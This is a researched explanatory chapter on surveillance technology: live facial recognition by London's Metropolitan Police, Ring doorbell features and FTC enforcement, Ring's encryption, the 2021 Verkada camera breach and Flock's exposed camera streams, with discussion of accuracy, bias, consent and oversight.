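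The share of false alerts also depends on how many people on the watchlist walk past, for the same reason that nearly all gun alerts in schools are false. If people on the watchlist were 100 times rarer on a quiet street than at the Met's usual sites, and the system were just as accurate, about a third of the alerts there would be false.

The Met's results are also much better than the 2022 test would suggest. At a threshold of 0.60 and with 17,000 pictures, the rate the laboratory measured would produce almost 900 false alerts in three million scans. The Met's higher threshold probably explains much of the difference. Its count also depends on officers recognising and recording each mistake, but it includes some mistakes that they caught early, since four of the ten people were never stopped.

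Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. Ten cases are too few to measure the size of a bias, but they are enough to cause concern. If 40% of the people scanned were Black and errors were unrelated to ethnicity, the chance that at least eight of ten false alerts would involve Black people would be only about 1%. The laboratory notes that the make-up of the watchlist can also affect who gets false alerts, so a list that includes many Black people could be part of the cause. To separate the two explanations, the Met would need to publish the ethnic make-up of its watchlists and estimate that of the crowds.

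The share of false alerts and the number of arrests imply about 1,800 alerts, of which roughly half led to an arrest. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, objects that police were not looking to arrest most of the people the system flagged. The police reply that checking on people under court orders is part of the system's purpose. In January 2025, cameras in Denmark Hill flagged a 73-year-old registered sex offender whom nobody had been looking for that day, and officers found him with a six-year-old girl, in breach of a court order. He later received a two-year prison sentence, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*.

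### Whether the officer's check corrects the machine

Police defend the technology partly by saying that a trained officer reviews every alert. Automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine, could weaken that safeguard. Outsiders could observe these reviews in the street during the Met's early trials.

Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, studied six trial deployments in which the system raised 42 alerts. Staff rejected 16 as not credible, and officers tried to stop the other 26 people. They lost four in the crowd and stopped 22. The system had misidentified 14 of those stopped and correctly identified eight.

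If all 16 rejected alerts were false, the screen check caught 16 of 30 known errors. In the year to September 2025, officers caught at most four of ten false alerts before stopping anyone. The software had improved greatly by then, but there is no sign that the human check had. The numbers are small, and the remaining false alerts may be harder to spot because they involve people who look more alike.

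*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) helps explain why reviewers miss these errors. In the experiment, 376 volunteers rated how similar two faces were. Some also saw a label saying that a computer or another person had already judged the faces to be the same or different. The label moved their ratings by a full step on the scale, whichever source it named. They could tell matching and non-matching pairs apart as well as without it, but they needed less resemblance to accept a pair labelled as a match. Telling officers to look harder may therefore not help much.

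In Carragher and Hancock's *Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks* (2023), people judged whether pairs of faces showed the same person after seeing the decision of a simulated system that was right more than 90% of the time. They did better with the system than alone, but not as well as the system by itself. They overruled many of its correct decisions and often failed to correct its errors, even on pairs that most people judged correctly without help.

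These experiments used still pictures and had no consequences. A police officer can also see how a person walks and ask for a name, and has a reason to avoid an embarrassing mistake. On the other hand, the simulated systems made errors far more often than the Met's system does now, and an officer who sees only one false alert in 180 has little practice at recognising one.

Experience alone doesn't seem to make people better at checking facial recognition matches. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues gave people lists of similar faces that software had picked from a passport database. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adults. Passport officers who used such software every day did no better than students, but specially trained facial examiners did 20 percentage points better. Shorter training may also help.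 In *Diagnostic feature training improves face matching accuracy* (2021), Towler, Keshwa and colleagues found that novices improved after being taught for a few minutes to focus on ears and on marks such as scars and freckles.

People also differ in how well they use a machine's advice. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams performing one-to-one face matching tasks* (2024), Carragher, Sturman and Hancock tested 160 people with a simulated system that was 95% accurate. The average person again did worse than the system alone, but a few reached 100% accuracy with its help. Police forces could use a similar test to select reviewers.

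Changing what officers see on screen might also help. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) combined scores that people and algorithms had given independently. One examiner and the best algorithm together were more accurate than two examiners. Independence is hard to achieve in the street, because an officer who gets an alert knows the system has found a match. A force could mix test pairs of similar-looking strangers with the real alerts, like the test pictures of guns suggested for Baltimore County, and require officers to rate each pair before the screen shows which alerts are real.

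Even a reviewer who suspects an error may not prevent harm. On 23 February 2024, the system matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with his brother, who was on a watchlist. Holgate and Farbey record that the officers who stopped him near London Bridge doubted the match but questioned him anyway and made him prove his identity. When he declined to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. South East Londoner reports that they held him for 30 minutes although he had shown them several identity documents.

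The Met stresses that nobody has ever been arrested because of a false alert. Thompson's stop would not count against that record because he was not arrested. His case suggests that officers should end a stop once they doubt the match and have seen credible identification. This rule would sometimes let a wanted person go if they had a convincing false document.

### Fixed cameras in Croydon

Until October 2025, the Met usually ran its deployments from a marked van that carried the cameras and computers. For a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, it fixed 15 cameras to lamp posts and other street furniture at both ends of the high street. Staff monitored the pictures remotely, while officers on the street talked to the public and responded to alerts. The Met says it switched the cameras on only when officers were present.

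Over 24 operations, the cameras scanned more than 470,000 passers-by and officers made 173 arrests, one every 35 minutes. The cameras produced one false alert, after which officers briefly stopped someone, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. Those arrested included a woman who had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years, and 37 of the arrests were for breaching court-imposed conditions. After the first three months, the Metropolitan Police's *100 arrests following new Live Facial Recognition pilot in Croydon* reported that locating a wanted person took less than half as long, on average, as it did with the vans.

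The Met also reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier, and violence against women and girls by 21%. It is much harder to tell whether the cameras caused this. With 173 arrests at a rate of one every 35 minutes, the cameras ran for about 100 hours, or little more than 2% of the six months. The arrests could still have reduced crime at other times, especially if some of those arrested were prolific offenders. But the Met's announcement doesn't compare the area with a similar one that had no cameras, and crime might have fallen anyway.

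An operator in a van can talk to the officers outside and perhaps look at the person directly, but a remote operator has only the picture. The officer on the street therefore has to notice if the person plainly isn't the one on the list. The Met could make this easier by sending the camera image, the watchlist photo and the reason for the listing to the officer's phone. It would also need to make sure any cancellation by the remote operator reached every officer before they approached anyone, as the failure at Kenwood High School shows.

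The cameras are also less conspicuous than a van. Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon* calls the pilot the Met's first covert deployment. The Met treats its use as overt and says it clearly signposts deployments. Signs can show that a scan is under way, but on other days passers-by can't tell whether a camera on a lamp post is off. A public log of each activation, checked by an outside auditor, would make the Met's assurance easier to trust.

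In January 2026, the Met said it had no plans to extend the pilot. By June, it planned to install fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by December and to expand their use across London more quickly in 2027. It intends to move the cameras as crime patterns change. A West End business group said it was working with the police to explore funding. Businesses have a legitimate interest in reducing shoplifting, but if they pay for cameras, where police scan faces could come to depend on which businesses can afford them. The written hotspot rules would limit that risk, because a camera still has to be at an authorised location.

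### Scanning many people to find a few

The Met arrests about one person for every 3,100 faces it scans. The police see this as an efficient way to find people who might otherwise take weeks of door-to-door enquiries to find, and say it affects everyone else for only a fraction of a second. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on the technology for the Met and nationally, describes the comparison of a passer-by's template as "very, very fleeting". Police could also stop far more people by mistake if they relied on officers' memories of photographs.

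Civil liberties groups object to the scan itself because police take biometric measurements of people they have no reason to suspect. Better accuracy does not answer this objection, and it would make the system more useful to a government that wanted to track its critics. Deleting the scans immediately prevents this use, unless someone changes the settings or adds the critics to a watchlist.

People may also stay away from places where they expect a scan. Under the Met's policy, authorising officers should consider this risk at sites such as protests, places of worship and clinics, but the policy does not ban scans there. In May 2026, the force first used the technology at a protest, an anti-immigration march in central London.

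Both sides cite public opinion. The Met says that about 80% of Londoners support its use of the technology. A poll by the campaign group Liberty found that 48% of respondents opposed facial recognition on high streets, according to Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition*. The two results may be compatible, since people may support a search for wanted criminals but dislike being scanned whenever they go shopping.

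### The courts and the Information Commissioner

In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled in *Bridges* that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. The force's policy had no clear criteria for who could go on a watchlist or where officers could use the technology, which left too much to individual officers' discretion.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, made a similar argument against the Met. The force rewrote its policy after they sued, and paid Thompson a settlement when the parties agreed to drop the claims about the old policy. The court rejected the challenge to the new policy on 21 April 2026. It held that the rules on who, where and why, taken together, prevented arbitrary decisions, and that the policy therefore met the standard required by the European Convention on Human Rights.

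The claimants argued that the Met could in practice choose almost any busy part of London. The policy allows cameras on access routes within about 300 metres of a hotspot. If that distance is measured from the edge of a hexagon, the permitted zone is about seven times the size of the hexagon, although cameras outside the hexagon must be on access routes. The ranking is also relative, so even a safe command area will have hotspots. The judges replied that crowds are not a criterion and that many busy places do not qualify. They refused to admit a professor's calculations of the policy's reach, because a broad power can still be lawful if clear rules constrain it.

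The ruling leaves open whether the policy is disproportionate or breaches the police's equality duty. The claimants did not argue either point, according to the High Court's summary of the judgment, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, also points out that this narrow challenge left questions unanswered. A court could still find a particular deployment disproportionate. Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, reported on the day of the ruling that the claimants were set to appeal.

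The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, can inspect what police forces do in practice. It began its audits with South Wales and Gwent, and ICO (2025) warned that the results did not amount to approval for other forces. Essex paused live scanning before its audit. According to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the auditors in Leicestershire could examine only retrospective searches, which compare a stored picture with a database, because the force was not scanning live at the time.

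The ICO audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer. The ICO found "reasonable" assurance of compliance for live scanning in Greater Manchester and West Yorkshire. It gave Greater Manchester a "limited" rating for retrospective searches because the force had no policy for using the national police database and had not defined who could do what. Live scanning attracts more public attention, but retrospective searches can be harder to notice because there is no van or sign to see.

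The auditors also told forces to check that they may lawfully use the pictures in their databases. Police in Merseyside have held back from using facial recognition because about 300,000 custody photographs are overdue for deletion, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. Police could use such a photograph to put someone on a watchlist even if they no longer had the right to keep it, and this problem would remain even if the system matched faces accurately.

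### A planned law and alerts from shops

On 4 November 2026, the government announced that it would replace what it calls a patchwork of rules with a specific law. A single independent body would take over and expand the work of the existing overseers, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). The law would require police to have the technology tested independently for bias and to use it only in an "intelligence led and proportionate" way. The government would also write a binding code of practice for the police in consultation with the new body.

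A statute would bind every force, and a chief constable could not rewrite it as they can their own force's policy. How far it restricted the police would depend on its wording. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) explains "intelligence led" as meaning that officers believe wanted people could be present in an area. That is true of almost any busy street, so on this point the law could allow more than the Met's current policy does.

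In extreme cases, the new body could take enforcement action that might end in a court injunction. It could not order a force to stop scanning on its own authority. Requiring a court order protects police from a regulator's mistakes, but it may take time, during which the scans could continue. Simon Randall, who runs the privacy software company Pimloc, complained to Biometric Update that the government had not yet explained who could see the data, how they could share it or how long they could keep it. The government is spending £11 million to triple the number of vans available to forces in England and Wales.

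The plan also includes a separate code for private companies, which is becoming more urgent. Facewatch, whose cameras scan shoppers in shops including Sainsbury's, B&M and Spar, announced a feature that alerts police when one of the "most serious offenders" walks in. The company planned to launch it in autumn 2026 and says alerts take four seconds on average (Stan, 2026, *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged*). Civil liberties groups call the feature a "dangerous escalation".

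A fast alert could be valuable to a shop worker facing someone with a record of violence. But four seconds leaves almost no time for anyone to compare the pictures before the alert goes out, so the police who receive it would mainly have to do the checking. The match would also come from a company's watchlist, not one that an authorising officer had approved for a particular place and day. Police could require Facewatch to supply both pictures, the reason for the listing and the name of the person who approved it, and refuse to send officers until someone had checked them. The private-sector code could make the same information compulsory and give shoppers a quick way to challenge a listing.

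## Ring doorbells and features the maker turns on

A household that buys a Ring doorbell owns it, chooses where it points and can take it down. Many cities had less control over their Flock cameras. But Ring, which Amazon bought in 2018, runs the software and stores the recordings, so it can add new functions long after the sale. Search Party, which looks for lost dogs, was on by default. Familiar Faces, which recognises visitors, is off until the owner turns it on, but visitors can't choose whether it is used on them.

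### Search Party

A search begins when someone posts a missing dog's details in the Ring app, which they can do without owning a Ring device. Amazon says nearby outdoor cameras then look for similar dogs. Ring does this by analysing clips that the cameras recorded when they detected motion and saved to the cloud, according to Popular Science's *How the Ring Search Party feature works*. It doesn't use live video, and a camera without a subscription that saves video cannot take part. If the software finds a possible match, the camera's owner gets an alert with a picture of the dog and the footage, and decides whether to share the footage. The search ends after a few hours unless the dog's owner confirms they are still looking.

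Ring emailed customers about Search Party beforehand and said they could always turn it off, according to T3's *New Ring cameras get Search Party feature that can find lost dogs*. The feature now runs in the United States and Britain. Ring's *Keeping your community safe with Search Party* explains how to disable it for each camera, and how to disable Fire Watch, a companion feature that looks for smoke and flames during wildfires. Only the account owner can change these settings, though other people with access to the camera receive the alerts and can share clips, according to Ring's *Be a hero in your neighborhood*.

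Ring searches a household's saved video before the owner decides whether to share a clip. Ring stresses that it shares nothing automatically, which is true of the clip, but an owner who missed the email may not know that these searches happen.

Few people change a default setting. When Ring offered a second login check as an option in 2019, fewer than 2% of customers adopted it, according to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023). Finding lost dogs is probably more appealing than typing in a security code, but far fewer cameras would still join the search if owners had to turn it on. That is the best argument for having it on by default, because a dog may pass only two or three cameras on its way out of the neighbourhood. Ring says the feature has helped reunite more than one dog a day with its family. Ring could keep much of this benefit by asking each owner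 in the app, before the first search, to answer yes or no to taking part.

### Familiar Faces

Ring launched Familiar Faces in December 2025 for customers with certain paid plans. Once the owner turns it on, the system looks for a clear view of the face of anyone within range, which is up to three or four metres for the sharper cameras. It compares the face with the owner's library of up to 50 profiles. If it finds no match, it adds the person as a "New Face", and the owner can type in a name, such as Chris. The next alert for that person reads "Chris at Front Door" instead of "Person at Front Door", and the owner can call up every saved video of Chris.

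The face processing happens on Amazon's servers. Ring (2025) confirmed in written answers to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, that it takes place "in the cloud, not on the device". Ring also said that it doesn't use the face data to train models.

According to Ring's help page *Familiar Faces*, Ring deletes an unnamed profile, or New Face, if the cameras do not recognise the person again within 30 days. A courier who comes every week can therefore stay in the library for years without a name. Ring deletes the whole library only after 180 days in which the cameras have recognised nobody, so a former babysitter's named profile remains as long as they keep recognising the family. If the owner deletes her profile, the system will detect her on her next visit and add her as a New Face.

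The main switch also covers future devices. If an owner turns the feature on for the front door and later installs a camera by the side gate, recognition starts there too unless the owner switches it off for that camera.

Ring does not offer Familiar Faces in Illinois, Texas, Quebec, or Portland, Oregon, "due to specific legislation". EFF reads the exclusion of Illinois and Texas as a strong sign that the feature could not survive legal scrutiny there. Ring might also believe the feature is lawful but want to avoid the cost of proving it. Either way, the exclusions show that Ring can withhold a feature by location, and does so when a local law makes offering it risky.

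### Whether an owner can consent for a visitor

The buyer's consent is the easiest to show. The account owner accepts the terms, turns Familiar Faces on and can turn it off. The evidence of consent to Search Party is much weaker, because Ring can point only to an email and a setting that the owner did not change.

Other members of the household depend on the account owner to tell them that their faces have been saved. A partner, teenager or lodger may pass the doorbell several times a day, and Ring only advises the owner to notify them. A conversation would settle the matter in most homes, but where one person controls another, a list of every video of that person is a record of when they left and came back. The FTC alleged that in May 2018 a Ring employee gave a customer's ex-husband information about the customer's recordings.

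Passers-by have not agreed to be scanned. EFF lists postal workers, political canvassers and children selling cookies among the people the feature will scan. When EFF asked whether Ring would seek consent from anyone except the camera's owner, Ring answered that the app reminds customers to follow laws that may require consent. Owners can ask a regular babysitter for consent, but they have no way to ask an unknown courier in advance.

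One person can consent for another only with some authority to do so, as a parent has for a young child. A householder has no such authority over a courier. People who walk up to a door with a visible camera may accept that somebody inside could see and recognise them, but they cannot tell from the outside whether the doorbell only records or also keeps a measurement of their face. A pedestrian on a pavement three metres away has not even approached the door. The system also cannot easily exclude people who refuse, because it would have to scan their faces to recognise and ignore them.

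A better argument for Ring than consent is that householders have always been free to notice who comes to the door and remember their names, and that the profiles stay within one account. That may justify recognising a friend whom the owner has named, but it's harder to see why it justifies keeping a stranger's profile for 30 days. London's Metropolitan Police immediately delete the face template of any passer-by who is not on the watchlist. Ring would still scan strangers, but it could delete the results just as quickly and save a new profile only after the person had accepted an invitation on their own phone.

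For now, anyone who wants their face data deleted has to ask the owner of each device. Amazon (2025) confirmed this in a reply to Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts who has asked the company to drop the feature. Markey objected that people would have to make a separate request to every home they visit. *Just in Time for Holiday Deliveries* (2025), from Markey's office, describes delivery drivers, including Amazon's own, as the people most at risk. Amazon's drivers typically make at least 150 stops a day. If one in 20 of those stops had a camera with the feature on, a driver would pass seven or eight of them every shift without knowing which they were, and could hardly refuse to deliver the parcels.

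Courts may decide whether these people have a legal claim. Charles Sigwalt, a Virginia resident who had visited friends and family who owned Ring cameras, sued Amazon and Ring in a federal court in Washington state on 1 June 2026. He seeks at least $5 million for a proposed nationwide class. He argues that visitors may never know face recognition is running, so Ring cannot rely on its customers to tell them, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon Ring sued over facial recognition feature*. Hagens Berman, a law firm for the plaintiffs, now lists the case as *Ortega v. Amazon*. According to *Your Face on File* (2026), on the blog SmarterArticles, the court had neither certified a class nor found the company liable by early November, and similar suits were pending against Google over its Nest cameras.

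### When Ring's own staff could watch

In May 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued Ring over its staff and contractors' access to customers' videos. Many of these videos came from cameras in bedrooms and nurseries. The complaint alleges that before September 2017, every employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could watch any customer's recordings, whether or not their work required it. One employee spent three months watching thousands of videos from the cameras of at least 81 women, and looked for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom". A colleague reported him, but her supervisor at first replied that it was normal for an engineer to view so many accounts.

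Ring also had people label customers' videos to train its algorithms. Until December 2017, its terms mentioned a right to use recordings for "product improvement and development", but not that employees and contractors might watch them. The FTC concluded that Ring could not know how often staff had misused their access, because it had failed to monitor them.

From early 2018, Ring limited research to videos that customers had posted publicly or that came from volunteers. From February 2019, most staff needed a customer's consent to open a private video. SafeWise's *What Amazon’s FTC Settlement Means if You Love Ring and Alexa* quotes a statement in which Ring said it had dealt with these matters "well before the FTC began its inquiry". The dates in the complaint partly support Ring, since the last of these changes came four years before the suit. But the complaint also describes an employee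 who gave people Ring devices and watched their videos until September 2019. Ring learned of that from a whistleblower almost a year later.

The settlement required Ring to pay $5.8 million for refunds, and the FTC later sent 117,044 payments of about $48 each. Ring also had to delete customer videos and face data obtained before 2018, along with any models and algorithms derived from them. The deletion requirement probably matters more than the money, because a company that deletes the footage but keeps the model still profits from what it took. According to the law firm Hunton, Ring must also run a privacy and security programme for 20 years. The order adds safeguards on human review of videos and requires Ring to tell the FTC about unauthorised access.

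### What encryption costs the owner

Restricting staff access to videos doesn't stop Ring's computers from opening them. Under Ring's older default, videos are encrypted in transit and in storage, but Ring's cloud services can decrypt them at any time. In September 2026, Ring began replacing this default in phases with Throw Away the Key Encryption (TAKE).

Ring's *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026) describes a design that encrypts video with keys that change every five minutes and are stored on the owner's phone. Ring receives a copy of the keys inside a secure enclave, an isolated computing environment that releases a key to another Ring service only to run a feature active on the account. After 24 hours, Ring overwrites its copy with the output of a one-way calculation, so nobody can work out the old key. If the owner later plays an old clip, the app shares the key with Ring only for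 that session.

Needing a key from the owner's app limits what Ring can do with old footage, but Ring still sets much of the policy because it writes the app that controls when keys are sent. The services that receive keys do not yet have to run inside enclaves, although Ring says it is exploring that. If Ring turns on a video analysis feature by default, the feature may count as "active" even for an owner who has never heard of it.

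Owners of most newer Ring cameras can choose end-to-end encryption, which leaves Ring without a copy of the keys. Ring's servers then cannot search the video, describe it or recognise a face in it. Live viewing and playback still work because the owner's phone decrypts the video.

| | Older default | TAKE | End-to-end encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can decrypt new video | Owner, people given access, Ring's services | The same, but Ring's services only for active features and normally for 24 hours | Owner's own devices |
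| Cloud AI features | Available | Available once the rollout is complete | Unavailable |
| Access for other household accounts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Video police can get from Ring | Readable, with a warrant or in an emergency | Encrypted files, according to Ring | Encrypted files |

Ring customers now lose fewer features when they turn on end-to-end encryption. *Using video end-to-end encryption (E2EE)*, an older Ring help page, lists 20 functions that customers would lose, including round-the-clock recording, which Ring now says keeps working. But turning encryption on still removes everyone the owner has shared the camera with. A couple with separate Ring accounts would have to choose between preventing Ring from viewing their video and letting both partners see who is at the door.

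EFF wants Ring to make end-to-end encryption the default. Amazon presents TAKE as a way to offer similar privacy while keeping the "full Ring experience". If Ring followed EFF's advice, many owners would probably turn the encryption off the first time a familiar feature stopped working. TAKE should protect old footage even for people who never open the settings, but an owner who doesn't want Ring to analyse new footage needs end-to-end encryption. Ring could reduce the conflict between encryption and features by running more of the analysis on the camera, as other makers do, although a cheap or battery-powered doorbell may lack the computing power.

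### Police requests and the Flock partnership

Police can get doorbell footage by asking the owner or by compelling Ring to hand it over. For years Ring made it easy to ask owners. By 2019 it had partnered with hundreds of police departments, and officers could send video requests to users near a crime, according to Gizmodo's *Ring Says Its New Encryption System Could Make It Harder for Police*. Ring announced in January 2024 that it would stop handling such requests. EFF (2024) welcomed the decision but remained sceptical of the company.

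Ring later brought the idea back as Community Requests, in which another company handles the footage that owners choose to share. In October 2025, Ring announced that Flock would join the programme. This would have let officers using Flock's software ask doorbell owners for video from a particular place and time, according to Engadget's *Ring calls off partnership with police surveillance provider Flock Safety*.

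In February 2026, Ring advertised Search Party during the Super Bowl. The 30-second ad showed a network of cameras being used to find a lost dog, and many viewers imagined the same network being used to find a person. Senator Markey's office cited social media posts that called the feature "dystopian," and it again urged Amazon to discontinue the feature.

On 12 February Ring and Flock cancelled their plan. Ring (2026) said the integration would have needed "significantly more time and resources than anticipated", and that no customer's video had gone to Flock because the integration never launched. Fortune (2026) noted that Search Party was unrelated to Flock and that Ring's announcement did not mention the advertisement. A Flock spokesperson later told Fortune (2026) that the company had not known about the advertisement in advance. Given the timing, the backlash probably played a part,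 but Ring's explanation could also be true, since a project that needs more time and resources than expected is harder to justify once it has become unpopular.

Despite the cancellation, police can still ask owners for video through Community Requests, which Ring runs with Axon, a maker of tasers and body cameras. Ring argues that owners can ignore any request and that every request is public. Its main example is a shooting near Brown University in December 2025, after which seven residents shared 168 videos within hours. One video led police to a new witness, who helped them identify the suspect's car. This is strong evidence that voluntary sharing can help in an emergency, but the people in the other 167 videos had no say in whether the police received them.

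Police need a search warrant to compel Ring to hand over video. A subpoena, which is usually easier to get, yields only account details such as a name and address. Under Ring's *Law Enforcement Legal Process Guidelines*, the company may respond without a warrant if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Ring normally tells the owner before it complies with a legal demand and after it responds to an emergency request.

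Ring says it has no access to videos under TAKE for these purposes, and a spokesperson told Gizmodo that police would receive only encrypted files and account information. After 24 hours, Ring lacks access by design because it no longer has the keys. During the first 24 hours, its lack of access depends on the enclave's rules, which Ring maintains, and a court might have to decide whether police can make the company change them. Under either form of encryption, police can still ask the owner for the video or seek a warrant for the owner's phone.

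Ring says that Search Party, which looks for dogs, does not identify people. When EFF asked whether Ring could find every camera that had detected a particular face, the company answered "No". Those statements describe the system as of November 2025. Ring already checks many households' saved clips for one dog and matches faces on its servers, so combining the two would take new software and a change of policy, but no visit to anyone's home. TAKE would make it harder to search footage more than a day old. But TAKE encrypts videos, and Ring does not promise in its paper that the same 24-hour limit applies to the face profiles stored in the cloud. A law could require Ring to get each owner's consent before searching their camera for anything new, though the person being sought would still have no say.

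## The Verkada breach and cameras left open to the internet

According to the FTC, Ring once let every employee watch any customer's recordings. In March 2021, hackers briefly gained similar power over cameras from Verkada, a Californian company that manages its customers' cameras from the cloud. They took over access that Verkada had created for its support staff. Strangers have reached other cameras even more easily, because Flock left some video streams without a password and thousands of South Korean cameras had passwords that were easy to guess.

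### Who may open a camera

Authentication establishes who is asking for access, usually with a password. A second factor, such as a code sent to a phone, protects the account if somebody steals the password. Authorisation determines what a user may do once logged in. A guard might be able to watch live video from one yard, while a manager can also change the alert threshold. Under the principle of least privilege, each account gets only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task takes.

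This principle is hard to apply to support staff. Take the invented vendor from earlier, with 10,000 cameras at 400 sites, and suppose a depot manager complains that the night picture is too dark. A technician has to adjust one camera and perhaps look at its picture. Letting every technician open every camera is the quickest arrangement, because nobody has to wait for permission. But if the vendor has 20 technicians, a thief who steals any one of their logins can then reach all 10,000 cameras.

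If each site instead granted access to one technician for one day, and no technician handled more than two sites at once, a stolen login would give access to about 50 cameras. Repairs would be slower, though, because a camera that failed at three in the morning might stay broken until a manager woke up and approved the repair.

Maintenance programs need logins too. A program can't read a code from a phone, so its credentials usually have to be stored where it can access them. An intruder may find them there, which is a good reason to give such accounts very narrow permissions.

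### One support login and 6,000 customers

Verkada's *Summary* of its investigation reports that the hackers got in through a customer support server that the company had misconfigured and left exposed to the internet. Staff used the server for jobs such as brightening the picture on a batch of cameras. It held administrator credentials for the maintenance programs, and these credentials also opened a web tool that let support staff and engineers use a customer's system as if they were that customer. The day after the breach ended, Verkada (2021) said that the credentials had let the hackers bypass its authorisation system, including two-factor authentication.

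The Verkada breach did not depend on a mistake by any customer. The hackers did not need a hospital login, so requiring two-factor authentication for all staff did not make a hospital any less exposed.

The FTC says that the hacker "had access to" more than 150,000 live cameras, and the hackers gave a figure of 150,000 in 2021. Verkada found that they had opened at most 4,530 cameras and had viewed video or images from 97 of its roughly 6,000 customers. The two camera counts are compatible because the FTC's covers cameras the hackers were able to open, while Verkada's covers those they may actually have opened.

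Verkada's own camera count is probably too high, because it includes cameras that the hackers saw only as a small preview picture. In the company's worst case, the hackers viewed each camera for an average of 11 minutes, or about 830 hours of video in total. They had roughly 29 hours, so they would have had to keep about 29 cameras open at once the whole time.

Some of the cameras were in very private places. The FTC's list includes psychiatric hospitals and women's health clinics, and Bloomberg Law's *Verkada Settles FTC Probe of Hack Exposing Tesla, Hospitals* (2024) adds police departments, prisons and schools. The hackers said they had reached cameras at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, the scene of a mass shooting in 2012, according to Fortune (2021). They also said they had seen police interviews with suspects.

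The hackers could use Verkada's AI as well as its video. They ran 15 searches for images of particular people at five organisations, and at four of them the results may have included labels that customers had typed in, such as a person's name. If they had stolen a login to a recorder without AI, they would have had to look through the footage themselves.

### What the logs showed

The logs were good enough to reconstruct much of the breach afterwards. *A CSO's perspective on the recent Verkada cyber attack* (2021), from the software company Okta, describes how the company went through the device logs with Verkada. The hackers had said they had gained deep access to Okta's corporate network. The logs showed they had spent eight minutes in Okta's account, downloaded archived footage of office entrances, and run no commands on its cameras.

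No one discovered the breach from the logs, however. *About the March 8 & 9, 2021 Verkada camera hack*, by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, dates the first access to the company's cameras to 14:51 UTC on 8 March. Cloudflare learned of the problem 27 hours later, when a reporter contacted it. Verkada says it found out ten minutes after that, at about 18:00 UTC. It then cut off the hackers within two hours.

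A simple rule could have caught the hackers much sooner, because they used one set of support credentials to open cameras at dozens of organisations in little more than a day. According to WilmerHale's *FTC Penalizes Cloud-Based Physical Security Company for Data Security and CAN-SPAM Violations* (2024), the FTC alleged that Verkada had no central system for logging and alerts and did not limit accounts by employee role. Verkada also acknowledges that its logs held too little information to show exactly how much live video the hackers watched, so a patient may never find out whether they saw her.

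### The 2024 order and what has changed

The US government sued and settled with Verkada in August 2024. Verkada agreed to pay $2.95 million for marketing emails that broke the law on unsolicited messages. It paid no penalty for the breach, which exposed video from hospital rooms, because the FTC Act generally allows no fine for a first unfair or deceptive practice. The email law does allow one for a first violation.

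The Department of Justice's *$2.95M Penalty and Permanent Injunction Resolves Lawsuit Against Verkada Inc* confirms that a court issued the order, whose other terms bar Verkada from misrepresenting its security and require a full security programme with regular outside assessments. According to WilmerHale, the programme lasts 20 years and Verkada must report new incidents to the FTC within ten days. These duties matter more than the penalty because another serious lapse could now put the company in breach of a court order.

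Verkada says its support staff also now need a token from the customer's administrator for each support request. The token gives access to video, images or audio only if the administrator allows it, and the administrator can withdraw access at any time. The customer's audit log records the grant. This applies the principle of least privilege, with the customer deciding what access is necessary. If the control covers every internal route to the cameras, it would have stopped the 2021 hackers. Customers cannot check that coverage themselves, so they depend on the outside assessors.

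Verkada (2026) now reports more than 30,000 customer organisations and 2.4 million devices, and is developing more capable AI search of video. A login with the same reach as the one stolen in 2021 would give access to five times as many customers' systems, with better tools for finding people in the video.

### Flock's open streams

The Verkada hackers needed credentials, but in December 2025 some Flock cameras turned out to require none. 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* reported that anyone could watch live video from at least 60 cameras, open their control panels, download 30 days of recordings and change settings. The cameras were Condors, which turn and zoom and can follow people automatically. The technologist Benn Jordan and the security researcher Jon Gaines found them, and a 404 Media reporter confirmed the exposure by standing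 in front of one in Bakersfield, California, and watching himself on his phone. Other streams showed a playground and a man rollerblading along a path in Georgia.

Flock Safety's *Update on Limited Condor Device Configuration Issue* (2025) described the exposure of its Condor cameras as a limited configuration issue in a troubleshooting tool, which the company had corrected. Flock said that the tool did not allow camera control and that the video was comparable to what anyone can see from a public road. The claim about camera control conflicts with 404 Media's account and with WPTV's *Flock Safety exposed live police camera feeds in internet data breach*, which reported that outsiders could manipulate the feeds. Flock may have meant only that nobody could steer the lens. The comparison with a public road is weak because a passer-by cannot watch the past 30 days of footage from a playground.

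The police who used the cameras had little chance of noticing the exposure. In Cedar Rapids, Iowa, they learned from Flock that strangers could have watched their downtown cameras (Nieland, 2025, *Vendor error ‘exposed’ some Cedar Rapids police cameras*).

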